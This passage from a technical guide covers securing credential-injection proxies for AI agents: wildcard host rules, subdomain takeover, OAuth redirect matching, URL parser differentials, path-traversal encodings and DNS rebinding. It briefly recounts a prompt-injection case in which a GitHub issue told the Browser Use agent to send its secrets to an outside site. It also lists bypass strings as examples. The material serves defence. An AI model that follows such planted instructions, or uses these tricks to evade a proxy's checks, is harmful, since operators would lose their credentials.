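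Ory's fix applies this boundary to wildcards in its programs' lists of allowed return URLs (where a user may go after signing in) and origins (sites whose scripts may call a service from a browser). A wildcard now works only if it stays within a subdomain label and a registrable domain follows it. `https://*.example.co.uk` is valid, but `https://*.co.uk` and `https://*.vercel.app` are not, because anyone can register a name under `co.uk` or deploy a site under `vercel.app`. `https://www.example.*` is also invalid, since an attacker could register `example` under another suffix.

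Ory's programs enforce the rule at different times. Kratos, which handles sign-in, drops unsafe return URLs when it loads its configuration, while the programs check origins on each request. Either way, an upgrade can block addresses that used to work, and the release notes advise administrators to replace unsafe patterns beforehand. Ory still allows the catch-all `*`. Some public services want to accept every origin, but a binding rule has no use for a catch-all. According to *network proxy*, a guide to a proxy in a fork of the Codex coding agent, the proxy rejects a bare asterisk even in the allowlist.

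fnox has a simpler safeguard, which requires at least two labels after the asterisk. It rejects `*.com`, but `*.co.uk` and `*.github.io` both have two labels and meet the condition. This is dot-counting again, with the same weakness. The manual makes up for it with a warning to use wildcards only for domains the operator controls or fully trusts. A proxy could reject the obvious mistakes by consulting the Public Suffix List, including its private section, whenever it loads a rule.

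The list can show that a wildcard is unsafe, but not that one is safe. A company might give each customer a name under example.com without ever requesting an entry. The list would then provide no way to distinguish example.com from the domain of a firm with a single website.

### Who can create a name under example.com

In a large company, people other than the network administrators can usually create subdomains of the main domain. A marketing team may point a subdomain at an outside website builder, and a development team may run a system that automatically creates one for every proposed code change. Some companies hand part of the domain to a supplier, who can then create subdomains there without asking anyone.

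If customers can create names, the operator should also find out who runs the servers behind them. On a hosting platform, requests to a customer's name usually reach the customer's own code, which can read every header, including a token. On a storage service, a customer may choose the first label of bucket.s3.example.com, but the provider's software receives the token and answers the request. The customer sees only what the provider exposes through logs and settings. A wildcard is therefore less dangerous for a storage service, but attackers can still hold accounts behind the permitted names.

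Attackers can also take over names that a company has forgotten. A typical subdomain takeover has four steps.

1. A company creates campaign.example.com for a promotion and adds a DNS record that points the name to an outside hosting provider.
2. The promotion ends. The company closes its account with the provider but forgets to delete the DNS record.
3. An attacker opens an account with the same provider and asks it to serve campaign.example.com. The old record still sends visitors there, so they now reach the attacker's site.
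4. The attacker requests a certificate. To check who controls the name, a certificate authority can ask for a particular file at that address, and the attacker's site supplies it.

The attacker now has a host under example.com with a valid certificate. A proxy with a rule for `*.example.com` will match the name, verify the certificate and send the secret. A rule for api.example.com isn't affected unless the company abandons that name too. Some hosting providers prevent the third step by requiring a fresh DNS record as proof of ownership, but a proxy operator can't assume they all do.

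With a wildcard, the secret is only as safe as the least carefully managed name that matches. Suppose a domain has 200 subdomains, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of coming under an attacker's control during a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for an exact host. These figures are invented, and real failures aren't independent, but they show how a small risk for each name can become a large one for the wildcard.

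Operators can reduce the risk on their own domains by deleting the DNS record before they close the hosting account. They can also look for names they don't recognize in the public Certificate Transparency logs, where certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. The logs can also show many of the names under another company's domain, but not how carefully that company manages them.

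### OAuth and the redirect address

OAuth is a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the user's password. It involves a similar destination problem, but its rule is stricter than the one browsers use for cookies. In the most common form of OAuth, the user's browser carries a temporary credential from one server to another.

1. The application sends the browser to the authorization server, which handles sign-in. The link includes the application's identifier and a redirect URI, the address where the browser should go afterwards.
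2. The user signs in and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect URI and adds an authorization code to the address.
4. The application receives the code and exchanges it for an access token.

Anyone can write the link in the first step. An attacker could copy the application's identifier, put attacker.example in the redirect URI and persuade a user to click. If the user has approved the application before, the authorization server may not ask for approval again. An untrusted party could therefore misdirect the server, just as it could misdirect the credential proxy. To guard against this, the server compares the redirect URI with addresses that the application's developer registered in advance.

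The original OAuth 2.0 standard, RFC 6749, recommended that developers register complete redirect addresses but allowed servers to accept partial ones, and some servers added wildcards or compared only the beginning of the address. If the registered address was `https://*.example.com/*`, an attacker who had taken over campaign.example.com could put that host in the link and collect the authorization code there. A loosely matched path could also expose the code, because the attacker could choose a page on the correct host that forwards visitors to other sites.

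A stolen code doesn't always give an attacker access to the account. The authorization server may require the application's own secret before it exchanges the code, although the attacker can sometimes get around this by submitting the code in their own session with the application. An extension called PKCE makes both attacks harder by requiring a random value that only the program that began the sign-in has.

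RFC 9700, the Internet Engineering Task Force's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires authorization servers to check that a redirect URI matches a registered one character for character. The server doesn't have to parse the URIs, so it can't misinterpret a dot, a slash or an unusual encoding. Developers who want to return users to different pages can register one URI and keep track of the intended page themselves, often with OAuth's `state` parameter, which the server returns unchanged.

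RFC 9700 makes one exception, which lets the port number vary in a desktop application's localhost redirect URI. These applications often receive the code by running a small web server on the user's machine, and they may not know beforehand which port will be free. The code still goes to the same machine whichever port is used.

### Where the comparison with secrets holds

The proxy can adopt exact matching for the scheme, host and port for the same reason: every extra destination a rule accepts is another an attacker can name. It can't match the whole URL exactly, though. An application has a handful of redirect addresses, but an agent needs thousands of different paths and query strings at api.github.com, so paths need patterns even when hosts don't.

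Once a credential proxy has matched a request to an exact rule, it can also take the host name from the rule and discard the agent's spelling of it. The agent then only selects a destination from the operator's list, which brings the rule closer to Hardy's capability. OAuth can't use this protection because an authorization server has to send the browser to an address from the link, or at least to one that matches it. With a wildcard, the proxy has to copy at least one label from the agent's request.

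A mistake by the proxy usually has worse consequences than one by the authorization server. An authorization code works once, and RFC 6749 recommends a lifetime of no more than ten minutes, but an API key may work for months from any machine. The authorization server also leaves the connection to the browser, while the proxy connects to the destination itself and so must do more than check the name.

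OAuth's localhost exception shouldn't carry over to credential proxies. In OAuth, the program on the user's machine is the intended recipient of the code. With a credential proxy, the agent may be running on that machine, and it could collect the secret if it can receive requests on any local port.

A wildcard is harder to justify in a binding rule than in a cookie. A website sets the Domain attribute for its own cookies and can find out which subdomains it has. But a proxy operator often writes binding rules for another company's domain, and that company can add a customer-run subdomain without telling anyone.

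### Choosing a rule

The choice comes down to a few steps.

1. **Write exact hosts.** If the agent needs three hosts, the operator should list all three. Docker's built-in GitHub service covers six hosts without a wildcard, so a list of that length is clearly manageable.
2. **If the names aren't known in advance, look for a way to avoid the wildcard.** Some services offer a fixed host and put the region or customer in the path. Otherwise, a program outside the agent's control can add an exact rule each time the operator creates a new host.
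3. **If only a wildcard will work, find out who controls every name it could match.** A single party should create all the names and run all the servers behind them, and the operator should be willing to give that party the secret. A domain with customer-created names fails this test, as does any public suffix.
4. **Make the wildcard as narrow as possible.** It should match one label, and it should sit as far down the hierarchy as the service allows. `*.s3.example.com` excludes the company's blog and its old campaign sites, but `*.example.com` includes them.
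5. **Give the wildcard its own secret.** If one of the names falls into the wrong hands, the attacker should get a key that works only for that service and has as few permissions as possible.

If the third step fails, or the operator can't find the answer, the proxy shouldn't use the wildcard, even if some of the agent's requests then go out without a credential. For the GitHub token, the first step is enough, because the agent needs only api.github.com.

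## Reading the destination URL the same way at every step

Comparing whole labels protects the token only if the proxy connects to the same host it compared. In many programs, a checker extracts the host from the URL and looks it up in the rules, then a networking library extracts the host from the same URL again and opens the connection. Each uses a parser, code that splits a string into its parts. If the two parsers find different hosts in the same URL, a mismatch called a parser differential, the checker can approve api.github.com while the library sends the token to attacker.example.

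### The parts of a URL

A URL can have seven parts, and this one has them all:

```
https://user:pass@api.github.com:443/repos/example/app?tab=issues#latest
```

| Part | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| scheme | `https` | the protocol |
| userinfo | `user:pass` | an optional name and password, ending at the `@` |
| host | `api.github.com` | the server |
| port | `443` | the program on that server |
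| path | `/repos/example/app` | the resource |
| query | `tab=issues` | parameters for the request |
| fragment | `latest` | a place within the result, which the client keeps to itself |

The userinfo, host and port together form the authority, which begins after the two slashes and ends at the next `/`, `?` or `#`.

A proxy that uses CONNECT normally receives the host and path separately, not as one URL. But a plain HTTP request to a proxy has the full URL in its first line, and HTTP also allows a full URL there in requests sent inside a tunnel. Some proxies take the destination as a parameter.

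A proxy can also create the problem by concatenating strings. Suppose it appends the agent's path to `https://api.github.com` and then parses the result. If the agent supplies `@attacker.example/` as the path, the parser treats `api.github.com` as userinfo and `attacker.example` as the host.

### Two standards

Programmers can choose between two definitions of a URL. IETF's RFC 3986 (2005) is a grammar that defines which strings are valid and how to divide them, but it leaves programmers much freedom in handling invalid ones. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browser makers maintain, is an algorithm that reads a string one character at a time. It is designed to get a usable result even from a malformed string, because browsers have to open the links that people write. Many mistakes produce only a "validation error", which doesn't stop the parser. For example, the algorithm turns `https:example.org`,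 which has no slashes, into `https://example.org/`.

The two standards are unlikely to merge. Daniel Stenberg, who created the transfer tool curl, writes in *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022) that neither organization wants to take on the job and that each has members who distrust the other. Choosing one standard also doesn't guarantee that parsers will agree. *Equivocal URLs* (Reynolds, Bates and Bailey, 2022) compared widely used parsers and found that every one departed from the standards somewhere.

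### Disagreements about the host

Each URL in this table is harmless, but two programs could find different hosts in it.

| Feature | URL | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| userinfo | `https://example.com:x@example.org/` | example.org (both standards) | example.com (code that cuts at the first colon) |
| backslash | `https://example.org\a` | example.org, with the path `/a` (WHATWG) | `example.org\a` (the splitting pattern printed in RFC 3986) |
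| extra slash | `https:///example.org/` | example.org (WHATWG) | no host, with the path `/example.org/` (RFC 3986) |
| percent-encoding | `https://exam%70le.org/` | example.org (WHATWG) | `exam%70le.org` (parsers that don't decode hosts) |
| trailing dot | `https://example.com./` | the same name as example.com (DNS) | a different host (WHATWG) |
| letter case | `https://EXAMPLE.com/` | example.com (both standards) | a different host (code that compares bytes) |
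| international name | `https://faß.example/` | xn--fa-hia.example (WHATWG) | fass.example (the 2003 encoding that RFC 3986 cites) |
| IPv4 address | `https://010.0.0.1/` | 8.0.0.1 (WHATWG, which treats a leading zero as octal) | 10.0.0.1 (code that assumes decimal) |
| IPv6 address | `https://[::ffff:127.0.0.1]/` | the local machine, 127.0.0.1 (systems that map such addresses to IPv4) | an unrelated IPv6 address (code that compares text) |

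Some of these disagreements are more dangerous to a binding rule than others. A rule grants permission, so the token leaks only if the checker finds a permitted host where the library finds a different one. If the checker finds no host, or fails to recognize `EXAMPLE.com`, it refuses a request it could have allowed, which is only a nuisance unless the code treats a missing host as unrestricted. With a blocklist, by contrast, any spelling the checker doesn't recognize gets through.

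Userinfo and backslashes can defeat a rule that matches the host exactly. Given `https://a.example\@b.example/`, a WHATWG parser ends the host at the backslash and uses `a.example`, while a parser that treats the backslash as an ordinary character uses `b.example`. If the checker and the HTTP client differ in this way, an attacker can order the hosts so that the checker reads the permitted one and the client connects to the other, whichever parser the checker uses.

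Percent-encoding can do the same if the checker decodes a URL before splitting it. In `https://example.com%2F.example.org/`, `%2F` stands for a slash, so the host appears to be `example.com` once the URL is decoded. A program that splits the URL first gets a single host name under `example.org`, and whoever runs the DNS server for `example.org` can give that name an address. The IETF therefore requires programs to split a URL into its parts before decoding them.

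International domain names create a risk for some permitted hosts. DNS works with ASCII characters, so software converts other letters to ASCII. The old conversion turns `faß.example` into `fass.example`, while the new one turns it into `xn--fa-hia.example`, which someone else could own. If a rule permits `fass.example` and the checker uses the old conversion, a request to `faß.example` passes the check, but a library using the new conversion could send the secret to the owner of `xn--fa-hia.example`. Writing the ASCII form in the rule and refusing non-ASCII hosts in requests removes the ambiguity.

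IP addresses have the most spellings. Many systems accept octal and hexadecimal numbers, as well as addresses with fewer than four parts, so `1.2.3` can mean 1.2.0.3. Van Kesteren (2026) proposed a change to the WHATWG standard because its parser turned `https://①.②.③.④` into 1.2.3.4 without reporting an error. The standard now flags this as a validation error, but the parser still accepts it. A filter that works on addresses has to convert them to numbers first, as RFC 3986 advises. A credential proxy whose rules contain only names can simply refuse every address.

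### Disagreements about the path

Paths are harder to read consistently than hosts. The proxy opens the connection itself, so it can make sure the request goes to the host it parsed from the URL. But the upstream server interprets the path, and the proxy usually can't inspect that server's code.

Take the fnox rule that limits the GitHub token to `/repos/example/**`. All four of these paths start with `/repos/example/`, and a server could interpret any of them as `/repos/other/app`:

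```
/repos/example/../other/app
/repos/example/%2e%2e/other/app
/repos/example/..%2Fother/app
/repos/example/%252e%252e/other/app
```

The path with plain dots contains a dot segment, `..`, which means "go up one level" and so cancels `example`. A checker that only compares the start of the path will miss this. Most HTTP clients remove dot segments before sending a request, but a manipulated agent can write the raw request itself and leave them in.

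`%2e` is an encoded dot, and the WHATWG URL Standard treats `%2e%2e` the same as `..` in a path. A checker that looks only for literal dots can therefore approve a path that the upstream server then shortens.

The standards don't prescribe how a server should handle `%2F`, an encoded slash. RFC 3986 treats it as data inside a segment, so `..%2Fother` is a single segment and doesn't remove `example` from the path. But some servers decode the path before splitting it into segments, so they read `..%2Fother` as `../other`.

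The path with `%252e` depends on double decoding. `%25` is an encoded percent sign, so decoding `%252e` gives `%2e`, and decoding that gives a dot. RFC 3986 forbids decoding the same string twice, but two programs in a row can each decode it once without breaking the rule. This can happen by accident because a request often passes through a load balancer before it reaches the application.

Semicolons can have a similar effect. Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) explains that an older standard let each path segment carry parameters after a semicolon, and that RFC 3986 dropped this syntax. A server that still strips the parameters will treat `..;x` as `..`.

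The path comparison can also fail. A rule that permits any path starting with the characters `/repos/example` also permits `/repos/example-archive/app`, which may belong to someone else. The proxy should compare whole path segments, just as it compares whole labels in a host.

GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a path error in the Kubernetes proxy of Kite, a tool for managing clusters of servers. The error let signed-in users bypass their assigned permissions and read resources across the whole cluster. WHATWG advises against relying on paths for security where possible, so an operator who needs a firm boundary between repositories should set it in the token's permissions and use the path rule as a second layer of protection.

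### From web applications to browsing agents

Orange Tsai brought the problem to wide attention at the Black Hat security conference with *A New Era of SSRF* (2017). SSRF, or server-side request forgery, means getting a server to send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. Tsai used a fuzzer, a program that generates many odd inputs, and found previously unknown flaws in the built-in libraries of Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby, Java and JavaScript, and in the download tools Wget and cURL. He traced the flaws to inconsistencies between the code that parses a URL and the code that requests it.

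Five years later, the security companies Claroty and Snyk found that the problem was still common. According to Claroty's *Exploiting URL parsing confusion*, they tested 16 libraries and tools:

- Python's urllib, urllib3, rfc3986 and httptools
- Java's URL and URI classes
- Node.js's url and url-parse
- one library each for .NET, PHP, Go, Ruby and Perl
- curl's library, Wget and Chrome

The researchers sorted the disagreements into five categories: missing or malformed schemes, irregular numbers of slashes, backslashes, percent-encoding, and URLs that need a parser specific to their scheme. Snyk, in its account of the same work, counts 15 libraries and leaves out the last category. When Snyk gave the Python libraries `http:///google.com`, most found no host, while curl and JavaScript's `fetch` ignored the extra slash and contacted Google. Two Python libraries sent a request to 127.0.0.1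 when the researchers gave them a percent-encoded version of that address.

The researchers also found eight vulnerabilities in real software. Several were open redirects, in which a trusted site sends its visitor to an attacker's. In Clearance, a login library for Ruby, the attacker put five slashes and their own domain after the trusted site's address. Ruby's parser removed two of the slashes, and the browser interpreted the rest as the address of a new site. Open redirects are less serious than a leaked key. The researchers also chose inputs likely to cause trouble, so the study doesn't measure how often parsers read ordinary URLs differently. That hardly matters for a credential proxy, since the attacker chooses the URL.

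The Log4j flaw described by Claroty is closer to the situation of a credential proxy, because it involves a list of permitted hosts. In December 2021 the developers of Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, tried to fix a severe vulnerability by restricting lookups to approved hosts, which by default meant only the local machine. However, the check and the lookup used different parsers. If the host was written as `127.0.0.1#` followed by the rest of an attacker's domain, the check stopped at the `#` and approved 127.0.0.1. On some systems, mainly macOS, the lookup treated the whole string as a host name and contacted the attacker's server.

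The same kind of fault has since appeared in Browser Use, an open-source AI agent in which a language model operates a web browser. Its `allowed_domains` setting lists the sites the model may visit. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) examined the code of version 0.1.44 and found that it checked a URL in three steps.

1. Python's standard parser extracted the authority.
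2. If the authority contained a colon, the code kept only the text before the first one, in order to remove the port.
3. The code accepted the result if it equalled a permitted domain, or ended with a dot followed by one.

The comparison in the last step is correct and includes the dot that careless suffix checks leave out. The error is in the second step, because a colon can also separate a user name from a password. The researchers permitted only `example.com` and tried `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`. The check kept `example.com` and approved it, but the browser would go to port 8080 on the local machine. Python's parser also provides the host without userinfo or port. Using that value would have avoided this error, but the check and the browser would still have used different parsers.

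Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2025-47241. Mudryi and colleagues rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 4.0 (medium). The higher score is easier to defend if the list is the only barrier between a manipulated agent and an attacker's server, as the researchers say it was in Browser Use.

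The paper also demonstrates credential theft in Browser Use, which had its own form of substitution. The researchers put instructions in a GitHub issue that told the agent to visit their site and submit every secret it had. Their test program set no `allowed_domains`, so the theft didn't depend on the parsing flaw, but the flaw could have let a similar theft succeed against an operator who had set the list.

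### Parse once, then rebuild

Stenberg and Snyk recommend parsing a URL once and passing the separated parts to the rest of the program. A credential proxy can also refuse any URL that two parsers might interpret differently.

1. Parse the destination where the request enters the proxy, and store the scheme, host, port, path segments and query separately. Split first, then decode each part at most once for checking.
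2. Refuse the request if its URL contains userinfo, a fragment, a backslash, a space or a control character, or if it has the wrong number of slashes after the scheme.
3. Refuse any host that contains characters other than ASCII letters, digits, hyphens and single dots between labels. Refuse it too if the last label is a decimal or hexadecimal number, because some software will treat the whole host as an IP address.
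4. Refuse a path that doesn't begin with exactly one slash. Also refuse dot segments in any encoding, empty segments, semicolons, encoded slashes and backslashes, encoded null bytes, broken percent-encoding, and `%25` followed by two hexadecimal digits.
5. Convert the host to lower case, fill in the default port if the URL has none, and compare the parts with the binding rule.
6. Write a new request from the stored parts, taking the host from the rule where it names an exact one. The Host header and the name in the TLS handshake must come from the same stored value.
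7. Connect by giving the networking library the host and port as separate arguments, and discard the agent's original string. If the library accepts only a full URL, assemble one from the checked parts and turn off any feature that rewrites it.

The library still has to look up an address for the host, which can go wrong in other ways.

For the first step, a proxy built on curl's library can also check a URL with the same parser the library will use when fetching it. The library has offered this parser as a separate function since 2018, partly in response to Tsai's talk. The checker and the library then read the URL the same way, but the proxy and the upstream may still read the path differently, so the path still needs the strict treatment.

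### Why refusing is safer than repairing

A proxy could repair a strange URL instead of refusing it, for example by deleting dot segments or turning backslashes into slashes. This would break fewer requests, but the proxy would have to guess how the agent's client and the upstream each interpret the URL. A repair can also create the sequence it is meant to remove. For example, deleting every `../` from `....//` in a single pass leaves a new `../`.

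Converting the host to lower case and filling in the default port are also repairs, but they are safe. Changing the case of a path isn't safe, because some servers treat `/Repos` and `/repos` as different paths.

Wrongly refusing a request produces an error that someone can investigate, which is less harmful than guessing the wrong host and possibly giving away the token. Ordinary clients almost never send a host containing a backslash or an encoded letter, so a refusal for that reason is worth recording as a possible sign of manipulation.

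Strict host checks cause few problems for legitimate requests. Some people put a user name and password in the URL when they download code with Git, but the client moves them into a header before it sends the request, so the URL that reaches a CONNECT proxy never contains them. Browsers and most HTTP libraries convert international hostnames to ASCII automatically. Cluster administrators sometimes add a trailing dot to a hostname so that the system doesn't try local names first, and they would have to remove the dot. An internal service that has only an IP address needs a rule that lists the address in its standard form.

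Strict path checks break more legitimate requests. A storage service may allow file names that contain two slashes in a row or a percent sign. GitLab's API accepts a project's full name as one segment, with the slash encoded, and the npm package registry does something similar for an organization's packages. Strict checks could break even the GitHub agent's requests, because a client library looking up the label `kind/bug` will usually send `kind%2Fbug`.

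In cases like these, the operator can permit an encoded slash at one position in one path if the upstream treats it as data. To test this, the operator can take a path that works, replace one of its ordinary slashes with `%2F`, and send the request. If the upstream returns the same resource, it decodes slashes before dividing the path, and the exception isn't safe. If it returns an error, the exception is probably reasonable, but the proxy should still refuse the segment if decoding it reveals two dots between slashes.

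## Connecting to the server that was approved

After reading the host name correctly, the proxy must still use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn that name into an IP address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for other machines. The resolver queries the domain's authoritative server, which returns whatever answer the domain's owner has chosen. The reply contains A records for IPv4 addresses and AAAA records for IPv6 addresses. Each record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which anyone may reuse it.

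A domain's owner can answer every DNS query for it differently, and a TTL of zero means programs should not reuse an answer. A program that looks up the same name twice can therefore get two different addresses. Suppose a proxy lets an agent read public websites but blocks internal addresses, and a manipulated agent requests a page from attacker.example. The times here are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Address |
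|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The proxy's checking code looks up attacker.example and gets a record with a TTL of zero | 203.0.113.10 |
| 1 ms | The code sees a public address and approves the request | 203.0.113.10 |
| 2 ms | The code passes the name, without the address, to an HTTP library | |
| 3 ms | The library looks up attacker.example again | 10.0.0.5 |
| 20 ms | The library connects to a machine inside the operator's network | 10.0.0.5 |

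The fault is a check-to-use gap, an interval between approving a destination and connecting to it, during which the answer can change.

### DNS rebinding in browsers

Attackers first exploited changing DNS answers in browsers, with a technique called DNS rebinding. A browser normally lets a script read responses only from the script's own origin (scheme, host and port). *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009; first presented in 2007) describes how an attacker gets around this restriction.

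1. A user opens a page on attacker.example, whose DNS record has a very short TTL.
2. A script on the page requests something else from attacker.example. The record has expired, so the browser looks up the name again, and the attacker's DNS server returns the address of a server inside the user's company.
3. The browser connects to the company's server. Because the host name hasn't changed, it lets the script read the response and send it to the attacker.

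The attacker doesn't have to break into any DNS server. DNSSEC, which lets domain owners sign their records, doesn't help, because the attacker can sign both answers.

In April 2007 the researchers tested a version of the attack that used Flash, a browser plug-in, by placing an advertisement on an advertising network. The advertisement retrieved a document from a target server in their own laboratory on 30,636 of 50,951 views, or about 60 percent. It succeeded less often on Macs, which cached DNS answers despite the zero TTL.

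Browsers tried to prevent rebinding by pinning, which keeps the first address for a fixed time regardless of the TTL. Internet Explorer 7 pinned addresses for 30 minutes, but if a name had several addresses and the current server became unavailable, the browser switched to another within a second. Plug-ins kept their own pins, so the browser and Java could hold different addresses for the same name. Pinning is easier for a credential proxy, which only has to keep an address for the length of one connection.

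The browser attack can still affect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) report that MCP's TypeScript and Python libraries left rebinding protection off by default for HTTP servers. A malicious website could therefore send requests to an unauthenticated MCP server on the user's machine. A credential proxy that accepts plain HTTP on a local address and adds a key could be open to the same attack. It should reject any request whose Host header isn't the local name it expects, a defence that Jackson and colleagues recommend for servers in general.

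### When the target is a secret

In the browser attack, the attacker wants a response from an honest server, but an attacker who wants the GitHub token needs a request for api.github.com to reach their own server. Owning attacker.example doesn't let them answer DNS queries for GitHub, so they have to falsify the DNS answer that the proxy receives, interfere with the proxy's network traffic, or persuade the proxy to use an address that the agent chose.

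That last route is possible with a transparent proxy, which captures a sandbox's traffic without any proxy settings in the agent's client. Each connection already has a destination address when it reaches the proxy, and the host name appears only in the SNI and the encrypted request. A poorly designed proxy might check the name against the rule and then connect to the address the agent supplied.

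Suppose the agent opens a connection to 198.51.100.7, the attacker's server, and gives api.github.com as the host name everywhere. Whether the token leaks depends on how the proxy chooses the address it connects to and whether it verifies the upstream certificate.

| | Proxy verifies the certificate for api.github.com | Proxy doesn't verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy looks up the name itself** | No leak | Leaks if an attacker can falsify the DNS answer or redirect the traffic |
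| **Proxy keeps the agent's address** | No leak | Leaks every time |

If the proxy keeps the agent's address and doesn't verify the certificate, the attacker doesn't need a DNS trick. The name matches the rule, so the proxy sends the token to 198.51.100.7.

If the proxy looks up the name itself, it ignores 198.51.100.7 and normally reaches GitHub. Without certificate verification, though, the token is only as safe as the resolver and the network path. Someone running a public Wi-Fi network could redirect a developer's laptop. On some shared container networks, one container can register a name that other containers resolve. DNSSEC can help here, unlike in the browser attack, if the domain's owner signs its records and the resolver checks the signatures.

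If the proxy verifies the certificate, the token is safe even when the address is wrong. During the TLS handshake, the server has to prove that it holds the private key for a certificate that names api.github.com and comes from a trusted authority. The attacker's server can't do this, so the handshake fails before the proxy sends the HTTP request. The proxy must verify the host name as well as the issuer, because some TLS libraries don't compare the name unless the programmer enables that check. Without it, they would accept a trusted certificate for attacker.example.

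Even when the proxy verifies certificates, it should look up the name itself. Otherwise the agent could use the proxy to open connections to any address on the internal network and learn from the errors which machines and ports respond. Modal's *Networking and security* describes a sandbox service that matches the SNI against its list and then resolves that name itself, ignoring the address the sandbox picked. Gondolin, another sandbox program, also resolves the name outside the sandbox when it opens the upstream connection. microsandbox's *Secrets* describes a check that uses both the TLS identity and the DNS answers observed for the sandbox.

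### When certificate verification doesn't help

Certificate verification defeats most rebinding attacks on secrets, but it has four exceptions.

Plain HTTP has no certificate to verify, so an attacker can steal the secret with just a false DNS answer. When plain HTTP is allowed, it is usually for internal services. For example, a ZenML tutorial has a proxy attach a real token to requests for `http://wiki.local`. But E2B, a sandbox service, adds stored secrets only to HTTPS requests.

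Developers often turn off certificate verification for a test server that has no proper certificate. microsandbox has a switch for this, which its test code uses. The risk is that someone may leave verification off in production, or turn it off for every host to make one work. sproxy, which also handles database connections, requires full verification by default and lets the operator disable it for an individual connection.

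**Private certificate authorities.** Many companies run their own certificate authority for internal services. If the proxy trusts that authority for every host, anyone who controls it can issue a certificate for api.github.com that the proxy will accept. The operator should trust the private authority only in the rules for internal hosts.

The certificate authority the proxy uses to intercept traffic carries a similar risk. The agent's environment has to trust it, but the proxy shouldn't trust it for upstream connections. If both use the machine's list of trusted authorities, someone who stole the authority's private key and could redirect traffic could impersonate GitHub to the proxy. By default, microsandbox saves one authority on disk and reuses it for every sandbox on the machine. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a separate authority for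 each sandbox, and fnox creates a temporary one whose private key never leaves memory.

An attacker who controls a host matching a wildcard rule, either as a customer or by hijacking a subdomain, can pass the certificate check without changing any DNS answer. Only a narrower binding rule prevents this.

### The same gap in agent tools

Several advisories from 2026 describe check-to-use gaps in agent tools. The attacker in these cases wanted access to internal services, including the cloud metadata services that supply a machine's own credentials. A similar gap in a credential proxy could therefore put more at risk than the secrets it sends.

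OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in ContextForge, a gateway for MCP servers. A function for testing connections looked up the host's address and blocked internal ones, but then passed the hostname to an HTTP client, which looked it up again. The problem was already noted in comments in two places in the source code. To exploit it, an attacker needed an account with a specific permission, and the gateway's administration interface had to be switched on, which it isn't by default. Version 1.0.3 fixed the flaw.

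MCP Atlassian, which connects agents to the Jira and Confluence work-tracking programs, had the same gap in a fix for an earlier vulnerability. According to OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026), the new check resolved a caller-supplied host name and confirmed that every address was public, but then discarded the addresses, so the connection looked the name up again. The researcher simulated the two lookups rather than attacking a running server, which proves that the gap existed but not how easily an attacker could get the timing right. Version 0.22.0 closed the gap.

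The example URLs in both advisories use plain HTTP. Over HTTPS, the internal server would have needed a certificate for the attacker's domain, and a client that verified certificates would have rejected the connection.

The second lookup can also happen in a different program. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858* describes a web-fetching tool that checked the URL and then gave it to an automated browser, which resolved the name independently.

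Other tools could be bypassed without switching a hostname from a public address to an internal one. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* reports that CodeWhale's URL-fetching tool pinned addresses but let a request continue if the first lookup failed. An attacker's DNS server could give no answer during the check, then return 127.0.0.1 when the tool connected. According to GitLab's advisory database, one guard in praisonaiagents, a library for building agents, never looked up hostnames, so an ordinary DNS record that always pointed to an internal address got past it. An earlier fix had made the guard recognize more ways of writing an IP address but did not address hostnames.

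### A safe connection procedure

To close the gap, the proxy has to connect to an address it has checked and send the secret only after it has verified the server's identity.

1. **Match the host name against the binding rules before any DNS lookup.** Permit.io's *Security*, the manual for another credential proxy, describes this order. The proxy neither looks up the target nor connects to it until a rule permits the request.
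2. **Resolve the name once, through a resolver the agent can't influence.** Request both A and AAAA records if the proxy can use both kinds of address. If the lookup fails, refuse the request.
3. **Check every address in the answer.** Refuse the request if any address is private, local or a metadata address, unless the rule explicitly permits that address for that host. Ignoring only the bad addresses would be riskier, because another part of the program might still use them.
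4. **Connect to a checked address, but keep the approved name for TLS.** The name goes into the SNI, and the proxy compares the certificate with it.
5. **Verify the certificate, then substitute the secret and send the request.**

Programmers can get the fourth step wrong by replacing the host in the URL with the IP address. The library then expects a certificate for that address and rejects GitHub's valid one, which tempts people to turn verification off. curl's `CURLOPT_RESOLVE` option supplies the address separately and leaves the URL unchanged. nr-vault's *ADR-026* (2026), a design record from a secrets store for the TYPO3 website system, adopts this option to close the gap between checking an address and connecting to it. If curl isn't installed, nr-vault's HTTP client falls back to a method that ignores the option, and the software logs a warning. It would be safer for a credential proxy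 to refuse to start in that case.

These are the main address ranges to refuse in the third step. The number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 10.

| Range | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1/128 | the proxy's own machine |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7 | private networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | machines on the same local link, and cloud metadata at 169.254.169.254 |
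| 100.64.0.0/10 | internal networks at some cloud and internet providers |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | networks for performance tests |
| 224.0.0.0/4, ff00::/8 | groups of machines (multicast) |
| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4 addresses in IPv6 form |

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* includes all of these ranges except multicast in the default list for its agent's proxy, and Jackson and colleagues recommend blocking multicast too. The operator should also block 0.0.0.0, which on many systems connects to the local machine, and 64:ff9b::/96, another range whose addresses can contain IPv4 addresses. A company that uses public addresses for internal machines has to add those addresses itself.

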